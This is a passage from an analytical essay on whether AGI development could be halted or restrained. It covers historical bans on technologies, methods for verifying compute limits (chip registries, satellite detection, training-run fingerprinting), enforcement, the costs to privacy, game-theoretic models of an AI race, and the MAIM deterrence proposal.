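- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several.

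The figures are very rough. Korzekwa says that faster vaccines would have saved many thousands of lives, whereas AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the number lost at between 100,000 and a million. Korzekwa also raises the main objection to his own cases, which is that the benefits were often spread over the public, so no company or official could collect them. Pfizer would not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month early. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* judges that oil companies would also gain little from geoengineering and might lose customers over it. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and mentions Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

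The three cases show how restraint can work without a treaty. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering because the subject was taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published one, and within two years the annual number had risen more than twentyfold. Scientific disapproval had held the field back for decades, but it depended on the most respected scientists continuing to disapprove. Many of the most respected people in AI run or advise the companies developing it.

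A slower mechanism held back nuclear power. Until about 1970, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them, as most technologies do. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost discouraged further building. Limits on selling AI might similarly slow research by cutting the revenue that pays for it. Korzekwa is very unsure how large this effect would be, because a developer may be able to make progress towards a dangerous system without selling much.

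Grace also makes an argument that doesn't depend on history. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the people who built it, it would be worthless to them, so they would have no economic incentive to build it. This is right for builders who expect that outcome, but those who believe, as Amodei does, that they can make AI safe would still have the incentive.

### Where AGI falls

Sandberg concludes from his survey that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and secretly, when the incentives to do so are strong, and when many parties share the decision.

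Of his examples of failure, encryption is the most relevant to AI. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption software, but programmers could send code abroad over the internet. Supporters of one program, PGP, even had its source code printed as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. Governments also could not keep the basic science of nuclear weapons secret, but they had more success controlling the materials and equipment, which are hard to make and hide.

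| Case | Military or economic value | Substitutes | Visibility of violations | Capable actors | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Modest for a nuclear power | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Low | Many states | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union cheated |
| CFCs | High | Good ones | High, from air samples | Many chemical producers | Since the phase-out that began in 1987, with a large breach in the 2010s |
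| Modified crops in Europe | Moderate | Ordinary crops and imports | High, from tests on plants | Many | Since the late 1990s |
| Recombinant DNA | High, but years away | None for many uses | Low | Few laboratories | About seven months, then rules |
| Human cloning | Low | Other fertility treatments | Moderate | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | Since 1997 |
| Mirror bacteria | Low so far | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Low | None yet | Since December 2024 |
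| Nuclear power, in some countries | High | Other sources of electricity | Very high | Many states | Decades |
| AGI | Very high in both respects | None for its full range | Low for research, higher for large data centres | Few at present, more as algorithms improve | Not yet tried |

AGI's potential value and lack of substitutes make it a harder case than earlier technologies. None of the restraints in the table required a country to give up something that might decide both its economic and its military position, with no replacement. Visibility depends on what a government tries to control. A ban on research would face the problems seen with encryption and Biopreparat, whereas large data centres and chip factories are easier to detect, as reactors are. The small number of capable actors also makes restraint easier for now.

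Maas is somewhat more hopeful about the historical record. He argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that governments built and forget the ones they dropped, so they underestimate how common restraint is. For example, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, although many still need proper study.

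Maas's correction is fair, but a list of this kind has its own bias. It includes hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft, which may simply have been poor investments, and dropping a poor investment is weak evidence of whether anyone would drop AGI. Nobody has a representative sample of technologies for estimating how often restraint succeeds. Maas himself says that AI mostly lacks the features that helped in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, or strong public aversion.

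The lack of a precedent that Sotala and Yampolskiy point to is weaker evidence than it sounds. Very few technologies are as general as AGI, and serious researchers thought hardly any might kill everyone, so there have been few chances to set a precedent. Agreements can also succeed with little precedent. When diplomats banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, the Red Cross said it was the first ban since 1868 to come before a weapon's use in battle. However, neither the weapon banned in 1868 nor the one banned in 1995 had already become central to anyone's economy.

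The record is more encouraging for delaying a technology than for giving it up permanently, since several of these restraints lasted for decades. But Sandberg found that none of the bans he studied was completely effective, and how much this matters depends on how much harm one violation can do. The ozone layer could survive several years of illegal CFC production. Korzekwa points out that most technological risks grow with the number of plants or products, but that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, even compliance as high as the Montreal Protocol's would not be enough.

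## Detecting violations and the price of enforcement

If a single violation could be catastrophic, the parties to a ban have to catch nearly every one, preferably before the forbidden system exists. Joy thought verification, or checking that others are keeping an agreement, would be difficult but not impossible. He argued that the difficulty is proportional to how hard it is to tell forbidden activities from legitimate ones. Governments had an easier problem in 1945, because military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were fairly separate and anyone with suitable instruments could measure the radioactivity from a bomb test. Military and commercial uses are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. This is partly why he wanted inspection on such a large scale, even though it would reduce privacy.

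His principle is a strong argument against a ban on research. A programmer looking for a better learning algorithm does much the same daily work as one improving a spam filter, and an inspector would have to understand both projects to know which to stop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how countries might check compliance with limits on research, but most of the literature is about chips. Inspectors enforcing a limit on compute would not need to understand the projects, but they would still have to find out how many operations each one used.

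### Whether anyone could build AGI unnoticed

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the legal scholar John McGinnis and the economist James Miller, who argued in 2010 and 2012 respectively that AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. This was a sensible view at the time, since in 2012 a graduate student in Toronto trained the image-recognition program AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week.

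The leading systems now need far more than that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre it tracked in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene about 824 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures estimate capacity rather than actual use, and Epoch AI expects about four in five such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

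Judged by electricity use alone, a small nuclear weapons programme may now be harder to detect than a leading AI project, whereas the reverse was once true. Centrifuges that enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on well under a megawatt.

McGinnis and Miller's objection is still a good one for systems somewhat behind the leaders. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in under two months. A cluster of that size draws only about 2 MW. Whether a dangerous project would be visible therefore depends on how large a site the first dangerous system needs, one like New Carlisle or one like DeepSeek's.

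### Finding the chips

Much of the current work on verification goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed that chips should keep limited logs of their activity, that developers should keep records that explain those logs, and that governments should track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. The plan covers specialised data-centre chips but not personal computers.

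Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight later proposals and divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part, because a cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst.

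New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a registered data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether.

This method would show when new chips go missing, but it would not show how chips are used or cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

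Parts of such a system already exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Export controls and customs data analysis are available now, while a chip registry and location checks need engineering work but no new science. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded request and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A few dozen servers could cover the world, and one estimate puts the cost below $1 million over several years. But this method shows only where a chip is, and it works only if the chip can respond.

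**Satellites and electricity.** Existing chips are harder to find, but large groups of them produce a lot of heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers look in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They then check building permits, company statements and news reports. They estimate that they had located 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. This is a good result for a research organisation working mostly from public sources, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

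Large sites are much easier to find than small ones. Researchers count AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, and 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably find sites of at least that size. Their evidence comes from one open-source program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are very few to base a threshold on, as they acknowledge, and a better program might find smaller sites.

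Satellite images and electricity records also produce false alarms. Cryptocurrency miners and many factories use large amounts of power day and night. Aaron Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that inspectors might visit all aluminium smelters to make sure none has become a data centre. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other computing as AI training. Inspectors can use both methods today to decide where to look, but neither shows what a building's chips are doing.

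An on-site inspector can immediately recognise a large data centre, count its chips and confirm that those the owner has declared idle are switched off. Ansari rates this method as ready for use, and nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often replace technical tools that are still unfinished.

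Inspectors can't tell which program the chips were running the week before, because the racks look the same whatever they compute. Visits also take a lot of labour and worry companies that have secrets to protect. The United States turned down inspections for biological weapons partly because of that worry, and an AI company may have more at stake, since a visitor who copied its weights would have its most valuable product. If inspectors can't establish what a site is doing, they can cut the power to the whole building. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this crude remedy as the guarantee behind all the more sophisticated methods.

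### Finding out what the chips compute

Shavit's main idea was to check the computation itself. From time to time, each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would keep a record of the training data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the resulting weights match the saved fingerprints. Chips used for a forbidden run would hold fingerprints that don't match any honest record of permitted training.

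Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a company uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. The other 99 percent were not involved, so if inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips.

The sampling works only if the company has declared all its chips, and the logging only if the chips are secure enough for their logs to be trusted. Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary features. Some technical problems he left open are still unsolved. Ansari classifies both proof of training and meters built into chips as still in research. He quotes one estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to matter.

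Baker and colleagues describe a second approach, which attaches separate devices to chips already in use. Some would record the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use and compare it with what the declared work should need. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of the first kind. The method would give inspectors raw evidence of what a cluster has done, but it doesn't address undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

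Simpler methods work when the owner cooperates. Programs that analyse power use, network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has tested them systematically against an owner who wants to hide the training. In practice, regulators rely on the figures developers report. Ansari finds no independent technical check on those figures in the European Union's AI Act, which uses the same threshold as the House superintelligence bill (10²⁵ operations), or in the American and British arrangements he examined.

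None of these methods can recall weights that people have already copied, and Shavit points out that ordinary gaming cards could run them. So inspectors have to detect a training run while it is happening, because if they only read the logs months later, they may be too late.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal what instruments miss, such as a secret laboratory or the purpose of an innocent-looking project. Baker and colleagues count three such sources: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. All three already exist and need no new technology. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile publicly disclosed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to inspectors. A defector supplied much of what outsiders know about the secret Soviet bioweapons programme.

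The weakness of relying on leaks to detect violations is that nobody can say in advance how well it will work. The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Leading AI projects now employ many people, some of whom have publicly criticised their employers. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know, and leaks may become less useful just as the systems become more dangerous.

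Human sources are the best hope for enforcing a ban on research, because they can report what a project is for. But a government that depends on informers has to decide whom to ask, how to protect them, and what to do about false accusations. Baker and colleagues warn, for example, that states could abuse better lie detectors. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also include monitoring where AI researchers work, which comes fairly close to watching the programmers themselves.

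### The price in liberty

Kurzweil warned that a ban would drive work underground, and argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that only a totalitarian government could carry out broad relinquishment. Together, these claims imply that a ban might succeed if the government watched everyone, which would take away their freedom, but would otherwise mainly stop law-abiding researchers.

Bostrom agreed with much of the first half of this argument and was more willing to accept the burdens of enforcement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to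 destroy a city, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people.

Bostrom hypothesised that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it leaves what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no global authority can solve the hardest problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. To show what sufficient policing might require, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that computers and officials would constantly monitor. He recognised that such a system could entrench a tyranny and did not recommend building it now, but he thought it might be warranted if the alternative were the end of civilisation.

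Bostrom helps to answer Kurzweil by separating technologies that let ordinary individuals cause devastation from those that are dangerous in the hands of a few powerful actors. The first kind calls for extremely effective policing of individuals, while the second calls mainly for better global governance. If dangerous AI needs a large data centre, it is much closer to the second kind. Inspectors could then visit a few hundred sites, as they visit nuclear reactors, without monitoring private citizens. Shavit rejects surveillance of citizens' use of their own computers, calling it "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Baker and colleagues likewise limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and suggest that the limit may help to prevent government overreach.

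This is a good reply as long as dangerous AI needs that many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that estimated how many data centres of various sizes existed worldwide. The last column below assumes the chips run at full speed, but a real training run would probably take two or three times as long.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Data centres at least this large | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
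|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 6 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between the figures above and below | 2 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 1.6 years |

Most of these data centres have nothing to do with AI, and the study probably missed some. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be hard to enforce with satellites alone, because a site far too small for them to recognise could reach it within a few months. Officials would also need good records of who owns which chips. A 10 MW site would take more than a year and a half to reach a threshold a hundred times higher, so officials could rely much more on satellites. The higher threshold would be easier to enforce with little intrusion, but it would also permit more capable systems.

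If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold each year, inspectors have to move down one row of the table about every two years. Better chips shorten that time, because they fit the same computing power into a smaller building. A 0.1 MW data centre fits in a shipping container and uses no more electricity than many ordinary businesses. Small offices and then home gaming computers come below that. By then officials could enforce a limit only by inspecting private property on a very large scale, and Kurzweil's objection would apply in full.

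Koopmanschap and Barten propose a partial solution. If governments have registered every AI chip and track each new one from the factory, they already know where the chips are and don't have to search for small sites. Lowering the threshold then makes enforcement more expensive but doesn't defeat it. This favours starting a registry early, while few chips are missing. It wouldn't help with gaming cards, which millions of people own and which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Governments could also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, so that the necessary compute falls more slowly. That would bring back the kind of surveillance that the limit on chips was supposed to avoid, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how much time it would gain.

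### Who punishes a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover what happens after somebody detects a violation. Within one country, regulators can fine a company, prosecute its managers or close its data centre, but governments are much harder to punish.

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone would fail if nations kept running their own uranium mines and enrichment plants. It proposed that an international authority own or control all the dangerous activities. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the uranium was for, so inspectors would not have to guess at intentions. This solves the problem that Joy later described, because the forbidden activity is easy to distinguish. A rule that all large groups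 of AI chips must be in registered facilities works the same way.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen representative, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to escape it by using its Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

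The system that eventually emerged is more modest. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. Shavit credits this arrangement with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 use nuclear power. Baker and colleagues explain that the IAEA refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the Security Council, rather than punishing violators itself.

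Detection and punishment of nuclear violations have both failed at times. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a bomb at others. The discovery of that work led the International Atomic Energy Agency to seek wider rights to look for undeclared activity. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, and the agency reported it to the Security Council the following year. But punishment failed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

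Enforcers of an AI agreement would have less time to respond and a harder political problem. North Korea's test came 14 years after inspectors found the discrepancy, whereas a training run lasts weeks or months. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have vetoes in the Security Council. If either country broke the agreement, referring it to the Council would achieve very little.

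Some researchers would therefore build enforcement into the chips. Each chip would need a licence that a regulator renews periodically, and would slow down or stop without one. Ansari rates the technology as at the research stage and the politics as speculative, because many states would refuse to let anyone else switch off their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This raises Baruch's difficulty again. If every government has to agree, the violator can block the shutdown, but if a majority is enough, hostile states could shut down the data centres of a country that has kept the rules.

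## Defection by rivals

Opponents of relinquishment expect governments and companies to reach a stalemate over AGI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Baruch Plan, with neither side willing to go first. If one side did halt, the others would carry on and win. Amodei also gives this as his first reason for rejecting a halt.

### The objection

If one developer stops, its rivals continue, so somebody builds AGI anyway. The developer that stops is probably one of the more careful ones, because it stopped for fear of an accident. A partial halt might therefore barely delay AGI and leave the work to less careful developers.

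If only the leading developer halts, how much this delays AGI depends on how far its rivals rely on it. Rivals that have been copying its results or distilling its models will slow down when it stops, but those with their own ideas and plenty of chips won't slow down much.

Hughes argued that a ban moves research to other countries. In his 2007 essay, he adds that countries that keep a ban lose the ability to do defensive research against those that never signed it or that cheat. The United States gave up biological weapons but developed a strong biomedical industry, and he credits that industry for the country's capacity to respond to such weapons. This comparison only partly fits AI. A laboratory can develop a smallpox vaccine without making smallpox more dangerous, but a defence against superintelligence might require a system nearly as capable, with much the same risk of accident.

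Moving a one-gigawatt data centre to another country is much harder than moving researchers. The new host country would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and the United States already restricts their export. Hughes's objection is therefore stronger against a ban on research than against a limit on chips, as long as the countries that make and own most of the chips take part.

Kurzweil made an economic version of the objection in Communications of the ACM, where he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". A country that gave up only AGI would lose less, because it could keep using narrow AI, but it might still fall behind a rival that had AGI.

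According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the economist James Miller suggested in *Singularity rising* (2012) that a state might start a nuclear war merely because it thought a rival was close to AGI. A state that was losing the race might consider a first strike worthwhile even though retaliation would kill most of its own people. Miller also thought most states would break a treaty against AGI, because they could do so in secret.

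Miller's fear of a first strike is at least as much a reason not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues this from the usual premise of those who want to race, that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat even a nuclear power. Other nuclear powers would then have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. A state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't know about the project, didn't understand its importance, or thought they could win the race themselves. But if its rivals have a real chance of winning, the state can't count on victory.

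### When building pays

A simple example shows when a state would want to build superintelligence even though everyone would be better off if all states held back. Suppose two states can each build it or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one builds and it succeeds, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, but haste makes a catastrophe more likely.

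Let p be the risk of catastrophe if one state builds and q the risk if both do. On average:

- a lone builder gets (1 − p) × 10 − p × 100;
- its rival gets −(1 − p) × 10 − p × 100;
- if both build, each gets −q × 100, because the equal chances of gaining and losing 10 cancel out.

| p | q | Build while the other holds back | Hold back while the other builds | Build while the other builds | Best choice |
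|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 | −9.5 − 5 = −14.5 | −8 | Build, whatever the other does |
| 20% | 25% | 8 − 20 = −12 | −8 − 20 = −28 | −25 | Do what the other does |
| 20% | 30% | 8 − 20 = −12 | −8 − 20 = −28 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

With risks of 5 and 8 percent, a state does better by building whether the other holds back (4.5 against 0) or builds (−8 against −14.5). So both build and get −8, although both would get 0 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think a race is inevitable usually have something like it in mind.

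With risks of 20 and 25 percent, neither state wants to build alone, since that yields −12, while holding back together yields 0. But if the other builds, building too yields −25, slightly better than the −28 from holding back. This is an assurance game, in which each state holds back if it trusts the other to do the same. With risks of 20 and 30 percent, holding back is better whatever the other does, so the states don't need an agreement.

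Detection can help even when a state is tempted to cheat, but only if it comes early enough for the other state to catch up. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are calculated as if the other state can't react, but training a large model takes months. If the other state notices in time and starts its own project, the cheating state gets −8 instead of 4.5. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of this is above 36 percent, since 0.64 × 4.5 is about equal to 0.36 × 8.

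Katzke and Futerman argue that the real situation is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They say verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. The example supports their argument at 20 and 25 percent. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability r, its expected loss is 28 × (1 − r) if it holds back and 12r + 25 × (1 − r) if it builds. These are equal at r = 0.2, so holding back is the better choice if the state thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 20 percent.

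That result depends on defeat being much less bad than catastrophe, but Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, as bad as extinction. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it fears both outcomes equally, it builds. If defeat counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10 in the worked example, with the same risks of 20 and 25 percent, a state needs to be about 77 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, so verification would have to be much better than they suggest.

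The incentive to defect also depends on the size of the prize. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy. If that possibility cut the value of the prize from 10 to 5, a lone builder facing a 5 percent risk would have an expected payoff of 4.75 − 5 = −0.25, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

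Rivals may also disagree about the risk. If one government puts the risks at 5 and 8 percent, it builds regardless. A second government that puts them at 20 and 25 percent would have preferred that nobody build, but it now builds too. If the second government instead puts them at 20 and 30 percent, it holds back and lets the more optimistic government go ahead alone, as the rivalry objection predicts.

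Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how high governments believe the risk is. At the original payoffs, building alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10/110, or about 9 percent. Nobody can measure the true risk, so evidence that persuaded both governments it was high could change their behaviour even if the technology stayed the same.

### How a race reduces safety

In the example, the risk rises by a fixed amount when both states build. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) try to explain where that extra risk comes from in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

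A success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety level, s, by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

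More teams raise this risk because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by being reckless. Information raises it for a different reason. A team that knows it is weak can reduce its safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay in front. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
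|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Contrary to the general rule, more competitors can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

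In the model's no-information case, going from five teams to four reduces the risk from 60 to 50 percent, which partly addresses the worry about careful developers leaving. But all the teams follow the same rule for choosing safety, so the model can't show what happens when the team that leaves was unusually cautious.

The model also probably exaggerates the danger between rivals who fear catastrophe more than defeat. At e = 1, defeat and catastrophe are equally bad. In the worked example, losing is worse than winning by 20 and catastrophe is worse than winning by 110, which corresponds to an e of about 0.18. With two fully informed teams and μ = 2, that value of e lowers the risk from 42 to about 9 percent. A more basic limit is that no team can decline to build, so the model describes a race that has already begun.

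The finding about information complicates an agreement to hold back, because inspections that revealed how close each side was to superintelligence could make a later race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent rivals from building trust. Ideally, inspectors would learn only whether a state was complying. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Carl Shulman's proposal to use AI systems as inspectors, which would have access to secrets but could report only violations. Both sides would first have to trust these systems.

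Katzke and Futerman cite a related explanation, that arms control is rare because states fear monitoring will expose other military secrets. They expect this to matter less for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian work and separate from the rest of the economy. That is doubtful while companies use the same data centres, and often the same models, for research and for their customers. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, judges traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and proposes an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

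### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people who accept the danger would rely on threats instead of trust. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

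"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would sabotage the project, beginning with spying. Insiders or hackers might then covertly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed poorly and its developers couldn't be sure why. If that didn't work, the state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually fire missiles at the data centre. Since every state could expect to be sabotaged, none would try to build superintelligence.

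Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, even without a treaty. Nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

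In the worked example, reliable sabotage removes the lone builder's gain of 4.5. A state could stop a cheat without catching up with it, whereas it would have to catch up under an agreement backed only by the threat of resuming the race. The result would resemble a forced pause on superintelligence, while both states kept using and improving other AI.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on when to act. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is easy to detect, whereas under MAIM it has to strike before the rival succeeds, relying on evidence from spies. Hendrycks and colleagues especially fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research for the next generation of AI. But companies can hand over research gradually, and an outsider may not notice when human researchers are no longer needed. If the outsider acts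 too early, it may destroy a data centre that was running an ordinary chatbot.

To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on the steps of escalation, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. Those measures make sense, but they would require much of the negotiation that MAIM was supposed to avoid.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but questions whether deterrence would stay stable. Better surveillance and security might make covert sabotage nearly impossible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, a state could deter its rival only by threatening missile strikes, and a mistaken suspicion could then start a war.

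The threat might also not be believable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An American or Chinese leader might reasonably doubt that the other would bomb a data centre and risk the nuclear war that Miller described.

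Sabotage would also become less effective as algorithms improved, because AI could be developed at smaller sites, which are harder to find. Destroying a site also wouldn't destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere. MAIM, like a compute limit, therefore works only if large computing sites are scarce. Katzke and Futerman favor using less force, because they think states that understood the danger would cheat only if they believed others were cheating.

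### American and Chinese positions

Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has offered to stop developing AI. In November 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that satellites could easily spot such a project and that China would not wait for it to succeed. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*.

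In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its officials have also called for international rules. At Davos in January 2025 the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence without good brakes, and six months later China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither the speech nor the proposal commits China to slowing down, and a country that is behind would benefit if the leader slowed down.

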